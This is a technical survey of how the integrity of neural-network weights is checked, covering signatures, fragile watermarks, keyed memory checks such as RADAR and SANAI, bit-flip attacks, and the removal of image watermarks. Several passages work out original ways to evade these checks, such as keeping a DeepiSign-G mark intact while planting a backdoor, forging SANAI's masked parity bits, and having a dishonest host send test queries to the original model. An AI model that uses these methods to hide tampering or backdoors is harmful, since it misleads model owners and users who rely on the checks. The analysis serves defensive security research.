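NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), operators still have to set up the signature check that runs when their servers download a model. Other gaps come from what the signature covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and metadata, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs prevents the attack. *What You Sign Is Not What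 You Run* (2026) concerns quantised models, whose weights are rounded to save memory. A signature on the original file can't be used to verify the rounded one.

Each new version therefore needs a new signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that some models exceed a terabyte and are impractically slow to hash on CPUs at every stage, so it proposes hashing them on GPUs. Checking a signature when a model loads also misses bits that change later in memory. Keyed checks such as RADAR and SANAI address this problem.

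### Reasons to put the check inside the model

Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) argue in *DeepiSign-G* that signatures are hard to distribute and manage. An owner has to store one for each model, and if a signature is lost or altered, nobody can easily tell whether the model is sound. A fragile watermark is stored in the model's weights and can also carry details such as the vendor's name and the training data's hash.

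This is a weak argument against signatures. A customer can treat a missing signature as a failed check and ask for another copy of the signature, which does not need to be secret. With a keyed watermark, the owner has to get a secret key to every checker and make sure it stays secret, which is harder than distributing a public key.

An owner can find out which blocks of weights have changed by hashing each block separately. For blocks of 2,048 32-bit weights, a 256-bit digest per block adds only 0.4% to the file's size. Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks*, object that a hash can't locate or repair damage, but the objection about location applies only to a single hash of the whole file. Repair needs extra information about the original weights, which a backup can supply.

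Remote models are a better reason to look for an alternative to hashes. As *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (2024) discusses, hashes may not suit a model on somebody else's server. A customer who can only send queries has no file to hash, and a dishonest host could report the correct digest while running different weights.

### Hiding bits in transformed weights

*DeepiSign* (2021) hides a message in an image classifier using a wavelet transform, which separates gradual from rapid variation along a list of numbers. Five rounds of splitting give 32 bands of coefficients. The scheme writes the message only in the last 16 of these bands, in the two lowest bits of coefficients at positions that depend on a secret scrambling vector. The message includes its own hash, so a program on the customer's machine can extract the message, hash it and compare the result with the included hash.

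The hash covers the message but not the weights, so any change to the weights that doesn't alter the hidden bits will pass the check. An attacker can work out how to make such a change from the public settings. The following attack is not in the paper.

The simplest wavelet replaces two numbers with their average and half their difference. For 14 and 8, these are 11 and 3. Suppose the hidden bits are in the 3. If an attacker adds 5 to both numbers, they become 19 and 13. The average rises to 16, but half the difference is still 3, so the hidden bits are intact. In the full scheme, he can apply the public transform, change the first 16 bands freely, and transform back. This gives him about one free number for every two weights, and he could train a hidden behaviour into the model within this limit. He never needs the scrambling vector, so making it longer would not stop him.

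*DeepiSign-G* uses a different transform and a key that also decides which weights go together. To embed a message, the owner:

1. puts all the weights in one list and uses the key to shuffle them into blocks of up to 2,048
2. applies the Walsh–Hadamard transform, which adds up each block's weights with different patterns of plus and minus signs
3. multiplies the resulting coefficients by a power of ten and rounds them to integers
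4. uses the key to assign each message bit to one of the four lowest bits of some coefficient
5. sets those bits and reverses the other steps to get the marked weights

Without scaling, a block with the weights 5, 3, 6 and 2 has the coefficient 5 − 3 + 6 − 2 = 6 for the sign pattern (+, −, +, −). The lowest bit of 6 is 0. To store a 1, the owner raises the coefficient to 7 by changing the weights to 5.25, 2.75, 6.25 and 1.75. The other three coefficients stay the same. If someone later adds 3 to the first weight, the coefficient becomes 10, and its lowest bit is 0 again.

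Abuadbba and colleagues hid one bit in each of about 1% of the coefficients. In a face recogniser, one batch of malicious retraining corrupted 48.9% of the hidden bits, before the model had learned the behaviour the attacker wanted. In a traffic-sign classifier, they set the 512 weights leading to the "Stop" output to zero, which corrupted 4.34% of the bits. This is close to the roughly 4.5% expected from the design. The classifier has about 11 million weights in some 5,400 blocks, so 512 scattered weights should hit about 9% of the blocks and corrupt about half the bits in them.

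These tests show that the mark detects ordinary retraining and careless edits, but none of the attackers tried to preserve the mark. In the small example, suppose the attacker adds 2 to the first weight instead of 3. The coefficient goes from 7 to 9, and its lowest bit is still 1. Every other coefficient in the block also moves up or down by 2, because each one adds or subtracts that weight once, so none of their lowest bits change. The attacker can therefore preserve the mark without knowing which coefficient carries the message or how the key ordered the weights.

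The same reasoning, which is also absent from the paper, applies to the full scheme. Changing one weight by δ moves every integer coefficient in a block of 2,048 by δ × 10ᵈ/√2048, where 10ᵈ is the multiplier from step 3. If this is a multiple of 16, none of the four lowest bits changes. With the paper's example of d = 7, the safe step is

16 × √2048 / 10⁷ ≈ 0.000072

An attacker could train a backdoored version of the model, then round each weight's change to the nearest multiple of this step. The rounding would shift a weight by at most 0.000036, probably too little to spoil the backdoor. If he is unsure of d, the same step also works for higher values, and a step ten times larger would also work for the next lower value. A few weights in smaller leftover blocks may need a different step, and a change large enough to alter d would break the mark. The attacker wouldn't need the key, but he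 would have to test the attack on a real model.

The calculation also weakens the claim that the scheme detects any modification. A random change to a single weight moves all of its block's coefficients by the same whole number. About one such number in 16 is a multiple of 16, so roughly one single-weight change in 16 would go undetected, even though a full block carries about 20 hidden bits. The scheme is almost certain to detect changes to many weights in different blocks, but a hash detects every change, including those to a single weight.

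The key may have a separate weakness. Abuadbba and colleagues refer to a 256-bit key, but in their implementation they chose the hiding places with the Mersenne Twister, a random number generator that was not designed for secrecy. They say a more sophisticated algorithm could replace it. Because the message contains its own hash, an attacker with a copy of the model can test guesses at the key, so a short seed would be dangerous.

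### Tying the mark to the weights

Gao and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with a deliberately bad scheme in which the owner sets the lowest bit of every weight to 1. Most changes to the weights would disturb some of these bits, but an attacker can set them all back to 1 afterwards. Gao and colleagues conclude that the check bits have to depend on the rest of the model, and preferably on a key too.

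A message authentication code would do both. The owner could compute the tag from every bit of the weights except those reserved for the tag, then write the tag into the reserved bits. Hiding their locations would then add nothing important. Secret locations matter in *DeepiSign* and *DeepiSign-G* only because the messages they embed don't depend on the weights.

### NeuNAC's secret directions

*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) presents a fragile watermark for networks in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, and keeps the transform used to embed it secret. An earlier scheme for images, *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform* (Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu), uses a secret key image to define a set of directions. It projects each block of the picture onto these directions and adjusts the block until some of the results contain a pseudorandom message.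 Rounding the pixels to whole numbers can spoil the message, so a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate solutions, searches for adjustments that survive rounding. *NeuNAC* applies a similar transform to a network's weights and uses a genetic algorithm to set their lowest bits.

Suppose a block has two weights and the secret direction is (0.6, 0.8). The owner reads the hidden bits from 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂. An attacker who knew the direction could add 8 to the first weight and subtract 6 from the second without changing this sum, since 0.6 × 8 − 0.8 × 6 = 0. An attacker who doesn't know the direction can't tell which changes cancel out. The trick with multiples of 16 also fails, because the numbers in a secret direction are irregular and no single step size works for all of them. *NeuNAC*'s secret therefore protects better against an informed attacker than *DeepiSign-G*'s.

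The number of hidden bits in each block still limits detection. If a blind change leaves each of s bits correct half the time, it goes undetected with probability 2⁻ˢ, or one in 256 for eight bits. Gao and colleagues say that *NeuNAC* misses some tampering and reduces the model's performance. *Neural Network Fragile Watermarking with No Model Performance Degradation* (Yin, Yin and Zhang, 2022) instead lists *NeuNAC* as causing no performance loss.

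Two other attacks follow from the design of such schemes, although they don't come from these papers. First, an attacker who can use the detector could make small changes and learn from the results which ones matter. This would be faster if the detector reports which blocks are damaged, because he could test a different change in every block at once. Second, if the owner marks two releases with the same key and the same message for each block, an attacker could copy a block from the old release into the new one, where it would still pass. With signed files, he could pass off the whole old release as current unless the checker knows which version to expect, but he couldn't combine parts of the two releases.

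### Marks that help to repair the weights

A self-embedding mark stores a rough copy of some weights inside others. Gao and colleagues describe an earlier scheme by Zhao and colleagues that uses the 12 lowest bits of each weight to locate damaged blocks and partly restore them. Their own scheme works on individual weights instead of blocks.

A 32-bit weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its order of magnitude, and 23 for its exact value. The scheme protects the first 11 bits, which give the weight's sign and approximate size. It uses the key to shuffle the weights of a layer into a circle, so that each has a predecessor. Each weight then stores a combination of its own leading bits, its predecessor's and the key, made with XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

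With three bits instead of 11, suppose the predecessor has 101, the weight itself has 011 and the key is 110. The XOR of all three is 000, which the weight stores. If somebody wipes the predecessor, the owner XORs 000, 011 and 110 to get back 101. The repair needs an intact neighbour, and Gao and colleagues report good recovery when less than 20% of the weights had changed. A repaired weight can be off by up to about 20%, because its finer bits are lost.

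Storing all this overwrites most of each weight. In a 50-layer image classifier, it reduced accuracy from 73.93% to 58.27%. The researchers then raised accuracy to 74.01% by adjusting the twelfth bit of selected weights. They kept whichever adjustments did better on the test set, so accuracy on new images is probably lower than 74.01%.

An attacker can also exploit the twelfth bit, according to a derivation that is not in the paper. This bit isn't among the 11 protected bits. The last nine bits of each weight are a second check, equal to the remainder when the first 23 bits, read as a number, are divided by 512. In binary, that remainder is the last nine of the 23 bits, so it doesn't depend on the twelfth. An attacker can therefore flip the twelfth bit of any weight, changing its size by 6% to 12.5%, and both checks will pass. The owner used these bits to raise accuracy by almost 16 percentage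 points, so they probably give an attacker enough control to do real harm.

Replacing the remainder with a public hash function would not solve this, because the attacker could recompute the hash. He also needs no key to reverse the sign of every weight in a layer, which leaves each XOR unchanged because the two flipped signs in it cancel. The paper's estimate that about one change in a million escapes both checks assumes random damage.

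### Checking a remote model with queries

Yin, Yin and Zhang's own scheme is for a customer who can only query a classifier. The owner chooses a list of labels as the key and trains a second network to turn random numbers into images that the classifier gives those labels. The training also makes the classifier's probabilities for each image as equal as possible, so that slightly altering the classifier's weights can change the label. For one such image, the most likely of ten classes had a probability of 24.5%, and five others had about 15% each.

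The owner gives the images and labels to the customer, who sends the images to the remote model and compares its answers with the labels. Any difference means that someone has changed the model. In one experiment, the researchers retrained only the last layer of several classifiers. With enough weight on equalising the probabilities, the share of correct answers averaged between 23% and 56%. With very little weight, every answer stayed the same, so the check did not detect the change. On a task with 100 classes, as many as 97% of the answers were still correct at one point in the retraining, so a customer who sent only a few images could easily have missed the change.

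The key in these experiments was the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on up to the last class, repeated to label 100 images. Anyone could guess this key, but the host must not know which queries are test images. A host who recognises them can keep the original model to answer them and give every other customer the altered one.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) note in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification* that earlier methods produced images resembling noise, which a host can easily filter out. Their method instead makes faint changes to ordinary training images. The average difference from the original is equivalent to less than half a brightness level out of 255, so a person would not notice it.

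But the host could spot likely test queries from the model's output probabilities, which the method makes nearly equal. He could run every query through the original model first and return its answer whenever no class is clearly ahead. He would send the rest to the altered model, including most images that carry a backdoor's trigger. This doubles the computation but requires neither the key nor the owner's images. Neither paper tests this attack. A query-based mark can therefore catch a host who replaced or damaged the model without expecting a test, but it is much weaker against one who has read the method.

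### When the checker holds the key

*DeepiSign-G* is meant for vendors who can't access a model after delivery. The check therefore runs automatically on the customer's machine, and the key has to be available there. Abuadbba and colleagues also expect some attacks to come from the customer's side. An attacker who gets the key on that machine can read the hidden message, change any weights, and use the published procedure to write the same message back. The message still matches its own hash, so the check passes.

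The other keyed marks in the weights fail in the same way. Someone with *NeuNAC*'s directions and message can embed the message again, and someone with Gao and colleagues' key can recompute every check bit. Tying the mark to the weights with a message authentication code doesn't help either, because whoever can verify a tag can also produce one.

A signature avoids this because the checker holds only a public key. An attacker on the customer's machine could replace that key or the checking program, so both need protection from alteration, but reading them wouldn't help him. The owner could also store the signature inside the model, although none of these papers proposes it. A typical 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 weights at published positions and could cover every other bit in the model. Anyone could verify it with the public key, and the only secret would be the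 owner's private key.

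## Keyed checks against changes to weights in memory

Checking a file's signature when a model loads can't detect changes made to the weights during the hours or weeks they then spend in memory. An attacker who can change them there doesn't need to alter the file. While the model runs, keyed memory checks test each group of weights as the processor fetches it.

### How a few flipped bits ruin a network

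A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. Reading one row of cells repeatedly makes charge leak from the rows beside it. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program without special privileges reads its own rows until bits flip in memory that belongs to another program.

Many networks store each weight as an 8-bit whole number in a format called two's complement:

weight = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + 2b₁ + b₀

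The bits 00000101 stand for 5, and flipping the top bit gives 5 − 128 = −123. Most weights are close to zero, so a single flip can turn a small weight into one of the largest in magnitude in its layer.

In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) showed how an attacker can choose which weight bits to flip. The attacker has the weights and a small batch of inputs, and uses gradients to find the bit in each layer whose flip looks most harmful. The attacker then tries these candidates one at a time, keeps the flip that raises the loss most, and repeats the search. Thirteen flips among 93 million bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, while 100 random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point.

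Graphics processors are vulnerable too. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped eight bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000. They attacked five classifiers that stored weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight can multiply its value enormously, and one such flip cut accuracy by 56% to 80%. They assumed that the memory's error correction was off, a setting that some cloud providers let customers choose.

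### RADAR's masked sums

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed an early keyed check for a device whose main memory is open to Rowhammer but whose small on-chip memory is safe. The attacker knows the weights and knows that a checksum protects them, but not the key or the grouping. The scheme works as follows:

1. The owner divides each layer's weights into groups whose members lie a secret distance apart. With a distance of 8, one group contains weights 0, 8, 16 and so on.
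2. A secret 16-bit key decides whether each weight enters its group's sum, M, with a plus or a minus sign.
3. The device stores a 2-bit signature for each group on the chip. This is the remainder when ⌊M/128⌋ is divided by 4, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
4. Whenever the processor fetches a group, it recomputes the signature. If the result differs, it sets every weight in the group to zero.

(These signatures are short checksums, unrelated to digital signatures.)

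Suppose a group has the weights 5, −20, 90 and 60, and the key gives the signs +, −, + and +. The sum is 5 + 20 + 90 + 60 = 175, so the signature is ⌊175/128⌋ = 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to −123, the sum falls to 47 and the signature becomes 0, so the device detects the change.

In one test, flipping ten chosen bits reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%. RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips. Zeroing the affected groups restored accuracy to about 61% with 512 weights per group, and to 66% with 128. With the larger groups, the signatures took up 5.6 kilobytes and the checks added less than 2% to the running time. A standard 13-bit checksum took up 36.4 kilobytes and added about five times as much running time. *Crossfire* (2025) points out that zeroing whole groups also destroys good weights, and that the damage grows with the number of flips.

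### Why a longer key would not help

Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to evade the sum check by making ten extra flips besides the ten harmful ones. The attacker pairs flips from 0 to 1 with flips from 1 to 0 so that their effects on the sum cancel. Detection dropped sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed close to its usual level when the groups used the secret spacing.

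Arithmetic not given in the paper shows why the masking key helps so little here. Flipping a weight's top bit changes the weight by 128, which moves ⌊M/128⌋ up or down by exactly 1. One flip in a group therefore always changes the signature. Two flips in opposite directions cancel if the key gives both weights the same sign, and change ⌊M/128⌋ by 2 if it gives them different signs. If the key's bits are independent, the flips cancel with probability 1/2, regardless of the key's length.

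In the example, suppose the attacker also flips the top bit of −20, changing it to 108. With the signs +, −, + and +, the sum is now −123 − 108 + 90 + 60 = −81, the signature is 3, and the device detects the attack. If the key had given the −20 a plus sign, the sum would have been 135 both before and after the attack.

The same chance applies to two flips in the same direction, and to any even number of top-bit flips in one group. It also explains why, in the paper's million trials on a layer of 512 weights, the check missed ten random top-bit flips at a rate of about 10⁻⁵ with groups of 32 and 10⁻⁶ with groups of 16. Random flips escape only if every affected group receives an even number of them and the flips in each group cancel. The chance of that is roughly 2 × 10⁻⁵ for groups of 32 and 6 × 10⁻⁷ for groups of 16.

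We can infer little from those low rates about an attacker who knows the groups, since he can pair the flips himself. If he pairs each of ten harmful flips with an opposite one, about five pairs should survive. Five well-chosen flips were enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy to 5.7%.

The main limit is the length of the signature, since even an ideal message authentication code with a 2-bit tag would accept one random change in four. The short key adds another risk, because RADAR takes the next key bit for each weight and a group can hold 512 weights. If the 16 bits repeat, the key always gives the same sign to two weights 16 places apart in a group, so opposite flips in them always cancel.

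RADAR therefore depends mainly on the secret grouping, which is a weak secret. Each layer has a single spacing, so even a layer of a million weights has at most about a million possible values, or 20 bits. The published experiments set the spacing equal to the group size, with an offset of 3, so the grouping is not secret if an owner keeps this setting.

The stored signatures need protection too. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, point out that an attacker who can alter a signature as well as a weight needs only one more fault to evade the check. Their own defence uses no key and stores each weight as a longer string of bits, chosen so that the most damaging changes require many flips. For 8-bit weights, the attacks they studied needed 11.3 to 12.4 times as many flips on average, and the weights took up at least 50% more memory. This protection holds against an attacker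 who knows everything about the model, but it only multiplies the attacker's work by a fixed factor.

### Parity bits hidden with a key

In November 2026, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues published a more ambitious scheme in *SANAI* that uses an error-correcting code to repair damaged weights instead of setting them to zero. Such a code adds parity bits to a message so that any two valid combinations, called codewords, differ in many places. If a few bits flip, the decoder can find the nearest codeword and restore the message.

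To protect a language model, the owner finds the layers most sensitive to errors and selects up to about 40% of the weights in most tests. A keyed permutation divides the selected weights of each layer into groups of 12. The top four bits of each weight in a group form a 48-bit message, and 88 parity bits allow the decoder to correct up to 12 errors. The owner uses the key to hide the parity bits in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, so the model takes up no extra memory. When the device reads the weights, it uses the key to recover the parity bits and correct the errors.

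The method handles random errors well. An image classifier kept 93.1% accuracy with 12% of the stored bits in the protected layers flipped, compared with 95.1% when undamaged. Without protection, its accuracy was already no better than chance with 8% of the bits flipped.

Hiding the parity bits also prevents anyone without the key from repairing the weights. With 3% of the bits flipped, accuracy was 94.7% with the right key and 44.6% with a wrong one. Rahaman and colleagues describe this as a light form of protection against piracy. This protection is very weak because a thief with an undamaged copy has nothing to repair and can add his own error-correcting code.

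The permutation matters more for security. In another test, a gradient search chose 500 harmful bits to flip in an image classifier. The classifier's error-correcting code could correct four errors per group. When each group consisted of adjacent weights, 22 groups had more than four errors and accuracy fell to 10.1%. With the keyed permutation, the same flips caused at most three errors in any group, and accuracy was 94.9%.

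This result shows that scattering the weights helps, but not that the arrangement needs to be secret. The search did not account for the groups, so a published random permutation would probably have worked just as well. Secrecy matters only against an attacker who chooses flips to overload particular groups.

### Attackers who know the code

Rahaman and colleagues tested such an attacker on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Without protection, 26 flips raised perplexity from 17.65 to 11,935.

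An attacker who knows the code puts 13 errors in each group he targets, one more than the decoder can correct. The table shows the perplexity after the decoder has done what it can:

| Errors | Adjacent weights, public layout | Keyed permutation, key unknown | Keyed permutation, key known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 48.1 | 17.65 | 50.4 |
| 260 | 769 | 17.65 | 137 |
| 650 | 37,635 | 17.65 | 1,170 |
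| 1,300 | 93,819 | 17.65 | 312,778 |

The attacker needed about 600 errors with the public layout to match the damage that 26 flips did to the unprotected model. With the secret permutation, even 1,300 errors did no lasting damage, because no group received more than three.

The layer targeted by the 26-flip attack has about 800,000 weights, which form about 67,000 groups. A rough calculation suggests that if errors fall at random among the protected bits, it takes about 200,000 of them before any group is likely to receive 13. The secret therefore raises the number of errors needed to make a group uncorrectable from 13 to about 200,000, a much larger gain than RADAR gets from its mask.

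An attacker who learns the key can overload groups again. Rahaman and colleagues say that each error then does less damage than under the public layout, citing their figures for 650 errors, but their other results do not support this as a general rule. At 1,300 errors, the attacker with the key did over three times as much damage per error as under the public layout. On a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker with the key did slightly or considerably more damage at all four error counts for which they give both figures. This is unsurprising, because a permutation that the attacker knows is equivalent to a public layout.

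The decoder still detected the damage in all of these tests, so an owner could have reloaded a clean copy. An attacker with the key might avoid detection by changing one valid codeword into another. A code that corrects 12 errors has codewords at least 25 bits apart, so the attacker would have to flip at least 25 specific bits, including the hidden parity bits. The experiments did not include this attack.

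### Protection that needs no key

The language-model version of SANAI is guaranteed to reverse any attack that flips only sign bits in the protected layers, even if the attacker flips all of them and knows the key, the layout and the code. Each group has 12 weights with one sign bit each, so such an attack can cause at most 12 errors in a group, and the decoder can correct up to 12.

In the largest test, the attacker flipped 1,174,405 sign bits in a language model with eight billion weights. The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell to 23.6%, about what guessing would give, and returned to 71.0% after correction.

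The guarantee holds only if a group has no more weights than the number of errors the code can correct. The versions that Rahaman and colleagues used for image classifiers do not meet this condition, because they had 16 weights per group with a code that corrected 12 errors, or 24 weights with a code that corrected four. Even with 12 weights per group and a code that corrects 12 errors, if every sign in a group were flipped, one more flip in any other protected bit, or one wrong parity bit, would exceed what the code can correct.

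### Weights outside the check

No key can protect weights that the owner leaves out of the code. In a test on a harder image task, the owner protected 10% of the weights with SANAI. After 500 flips, SANAI corrected every protected group, but accuracy was still only 1.5% because the attacker had damaged unprotected weights. The same problem occurred in the eight-billion-weight model when 20% of the weights were protected and an attack hit a layer just outside that set. Ten flips reduced the model's test score to 27.0%. The score returned to 71.0% when the owner protected 30% of the weights, which included that layer.

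The ranking that decides which layers to protect does not depend on the key, so an informed attacker who has the weights can recompute it, estimate where the protection stops, and look for harmful bits beyond that point. In the language-model tests that ranked layers by gradient and protected 40% of the weights, every reported flip landed inside the protected set, so those results do not show how much damage an attacker could do outside it. When the researchers ranked layers by the size of their weights, all ten flips of one attack landed outside the protected set, and the model performed as badly as it had without protection.

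The code may not cover a few important values. Quantised models round most weights to 8 bits or fewer, but usually keep some values at higher precision, such as the constants added to each neuron's signal. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) attack these higher-precision values in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. In one classifier, flipping a random bit in these values reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while flipping one in the ordinary weights typically had no effect.

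Almost any flip there does harm, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model's weights or search for the best bits. He only needs to know the architecture, to work out where these values will be in memory. On a real server, this attack brought the median accuracy of all ten models tested to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. Abumandour and colleagues list RADAR among the defences that do not cover these values, since it checks the top bits of the 8-bit weights. They did not test SANAI, but its code is also defined for quantised weights, so an owner would probably have to extend it to cover these values.

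### Masking is not authentication

SANAI also includes a small hardware circuit that checks weights on their way to the processor. The circuit receives weights one at a time, in order, so it cannot use a secret permutation. Instead, it uses blocks of 16 consecutive weights, whose starting points are not secret. Together, the top seven bits of each weight in a block form a 112-bit message, and the lowest bits of the first 14 weights hold the parity bits.

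Before storing the parity bits, the owner masks them by XORing each one with a bit from a secret keystream. The circuit removes the mask with the same keystream and raises an alarm if the result is not a valid codeword. The circuit adds only 0.41% to the accelerator's area. Rahaman and colleagues say that without the mask, an attacker could change the weights and recompute the parity bits. They argue that with the mask, someone who knows where the parity is stored "still cannot forge it without the seed".

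The following derivation, which is not in the paper, shows that he can. Write x for the message, P(x) for its parity bits and k for the mask. The memory holds

x and P(x) ⊕ k

where ⊕ means XOR. The code is linear, so for any pattern of changes d,

P(x ⊕ d) = P(x) ⊕ P(d)

The attacker flips the message bits in d and the stored parity bits in P(d). The memory now holds

x ⊕ d and P(x) ⊕ k ⊕ P(d) = P(x ⊕ d) ⊕ k

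This is what the owner would have stored for the altered message, so the circuit removes k, finds a valid codeword and raises no alarm. The attacker does not need k because he can calculate P(d) from the published code.

The simplest linear code has a single parity bit, which is the XOR of all the message bits. For the message 101, the parity bit is 0. If the mask is 1, the memory holds the message 101 and the masked parity bit 1. An attacker flips the first message bit and the masked parity bit, leaving 001 and 0. The circuit removes the mask from the 0 and gets 1, which is the correct parity bit for 001.

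SANAI's circuit uses a code whose generator polynomial, 100001101110111 in binary, is itself a valid codeword with nine ones. When the parity bits come last, as is usual, an attacker can use this codeword to flip one message bit and eight parity bits without detection. Other codewords let the attacker change any message bit. Each such change takes at least five flips in total, and changing a single message bit never takes more than 15.

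How much this matters depends on how the attacker changes memory. Rahaman and colleagues include compromised software in their threat model. Software that can write to the weights can make all the necessary changes at once. It could even replace the upper seven bits of every weight with those from another model and adjust the parity bits to match, and the circuit would accept the result.

The attack is much harder with Rowhammer, because only a few memory cells can flip. On the server that Abumandour and colleagues used, about 37 bits in a million were flippable. If these cells are scattered independently, the probability that five chosen bits are all flippable in a given piece of memory is about 7 × 10⁻²³. The attacker can try many codewords, blocks and pieces of memory, but the odds remain poor. This protection comes from the distance between codewords, and would be the same if the owner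 published the mask.

Rahaman and colleagues note that an undetected change must flip five or more bits that form a valid codeword, but they do not consider an attacker who constructs one deliberately. They also admit that their keystream generator is predictable and suggest replacing it with a lightweight block cipher. That would not help, because the derivation works for any mask, even a perfectly random one. In their ethics statement, they say that the scheme's keyed recovery "is not claimed to be a cryptographic guarantee".

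The same attack is harder against the scheme's software decoder, where the keyed permutation hides which weights belong together. Without the key, an attacker cannot tell which bits would make up a codeword.

The circuit needs a tag that depends on the key in a way the attacker cannot predict. Some standard message authentication codes, such as GMAC, also XOR a mask with a linear function of the data, but their function depends on a secret key, so the attacker cannot calculate P(d). With a well-designed 14-bit tag, a forged change to one block would pass about once in 16,384 attempts. Such a tag would also miss a few accidental errors, whereas the present code detects every change of one to four bits in a codeword. An owner worried about both faults and attackers could use the tag and the code together, but this would take more circuitry and more of the weights' low-order bits.

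## What a second secret adds, and how it is lost

Some schemes use a second secret besides the key, such as a permutation or a rotation. Together, the two secrets form one larger key. If each has 64 bits and an attacker must guess both before he can tell whether he is right, he faces 2¹²⁸ combinations. If he can confirm the first guess separately, he needs at most 2⁶⁴ + 2⁶⁴ = 2⁶⁵ attempts, so the second secret adds one bit.

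It can also add nothing. Suppose the owner of a model with the 2017 watermark applies a secret rotation R to the averaged weights w before projecting them with the matrix K. The reading is

(wR)K = w(RK)

and RK is just another random matrix of the same kind as K. The same is true of a secret permutation. In the earlier four-weight example, swapping the first and third weights changed the projection onto the column (1, 1, −1, 1) from −0.2 to 0.2. An owner who made that swap in secret might as well have drawn the column (−1, 1, 1, 1), which gives 0.2 without it.

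A second secret helps only if the attack needs it and the attacker's access does not reveal it. SANAI's keyed grouping of weights meets the first condition, but its parity mask does not, because an attacker must know which weights are in a group to overload it but does not need to know the mask. The fullest evidence on both conditions comes from output watermarks for image generators, where researchers have added secrets one at a time and attacked each one. In these schemes the generator's weights may be public, and the secrets lie in how the owner chooses the random numbers each picture starts from.

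### A watermark with no key

In *Neural Watermarking*, Tarhini, Noirault and colleagues attacked the Watermark Anything Model (WAM), which has no secret. One of its public networks marks a picture with a faint pattern that carries a 32-bit message, and another finds the marked pixels and reads the message.

Turning 1,000 marked pictures grey reduced detection from 100% to zero. To remove the watermark without losing the colours, the researchers marked 20 images of random noise and compared them with the originals. Of the watermark's variation, 99.6% lay along one mixture of red, green and blue. Along that mixture, the watermark was a nearly repeating pattern, which shows up as a few peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum. The researchers measured these peaks on 500 marked noise images and subtracted them from real pictures. The detector then found the mark in only 25% of the pictures,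 and the typical pixel had changed by less than five brightness levels out of 255.

A second version of the attack uses neither network. The attacker denoises one marked picture with a standard filter and treats what the filter removed as an estimate of the watermark. Subtracting the estimated peaks from other pictures with the same message reduced detection to about 20%. The attacker can also forge a mark by adding the estimate to an unmarked picture. The detector accepted every forgery at a setting where the forged mark changed pixels by about 1.3 levels. WAM's own embedder changes them by 3.6.

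Tarhini and colleagues attribute the attacks to the missing key, citing Kerckhoffs's principle. The missing key fully explains the first attack, which requires the attacker to mark images himself, but only partly explains the second. If the owner put the same keyed pattern into every picture, an attacker could still estimate it from the pictures, as he can from a series of models marked with one matrix. To prevent the second attack, the pattern also has to change from picture to picture.

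### A key that leaves the boundary exposed

The PRC (pseudorandom code) watermark uses a key and changes with each image. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public image generator, starts from a seed of 16,384 random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The watermark leaves the sizes of these numbers random and sets their signs to match a freshly generated string of bits. Without the key, nobody can feasibly distinguish these strings from random bits. To check an image, the owner runs the generator backwards to estimate the seed, then decodes the signs. The estimate is never perfect, but the code tolerates up to a certain share of wrong signs.

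*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to remove this mark without the key. The attacker also runs the generator backwards, then flips the signs of the numbers in the seed that are closest to zero and generates the picture again. If four of the numbers are 0.1, −1.2, 0.8 and −0.05, flipping the first and last moves the seed a distance of √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22, while flipping the other two would move it 2.9. The attacker doesn't know what the signs encode, but the detector fails once enough of them are wrong.

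Lee and colleagues report that flipping 5% of the signs takes a change of length 3, while random noise needs a length of 45, which is 15 times as large. Those figures are hard to reconcile with their table, where a change of length 2 already flips 4.9%. In theory, noise of length L flips a share arctan(L/128)/π of the signs, so it should flip 5% at a length of about 20. The attacker's advantage over random noise is therefore closer to a factor of ten, and it falls to about six if the attacker has to flip 30%.

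The gains on real pictures were smaller but still clear. In a test on 100 pictures, the attacker did not know the prompts and had only estimates of the seeds. A change of length 8 removed 31% of the marks, while noise of the same length removed 3%. An attacker with the exact seeds removed 12%. Lee and colleagues explain that the detector makes similar errors when it estimates a seed, so the attacker's estimates were better targets than the exact seeds.

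This attack does not contradict the proof that the watermark is undetectable. The key hides whether a seed is marked, but everyone knows that each sign changes at zero, so the key doesn't hide the boundary where the detector's reading changes.

### Hiding the boundary with a rotation

Lee and colleagues add a second secret as a defence, a random rotation A in all 16,384 dimensions. The owner makes a marked seed as before, multiplies it by A, and gives the result to the generator. The detector reverses the rotation before reading the signs. The seed's numbers still follow a bell curve after rotation, so the pictures are as good as before.

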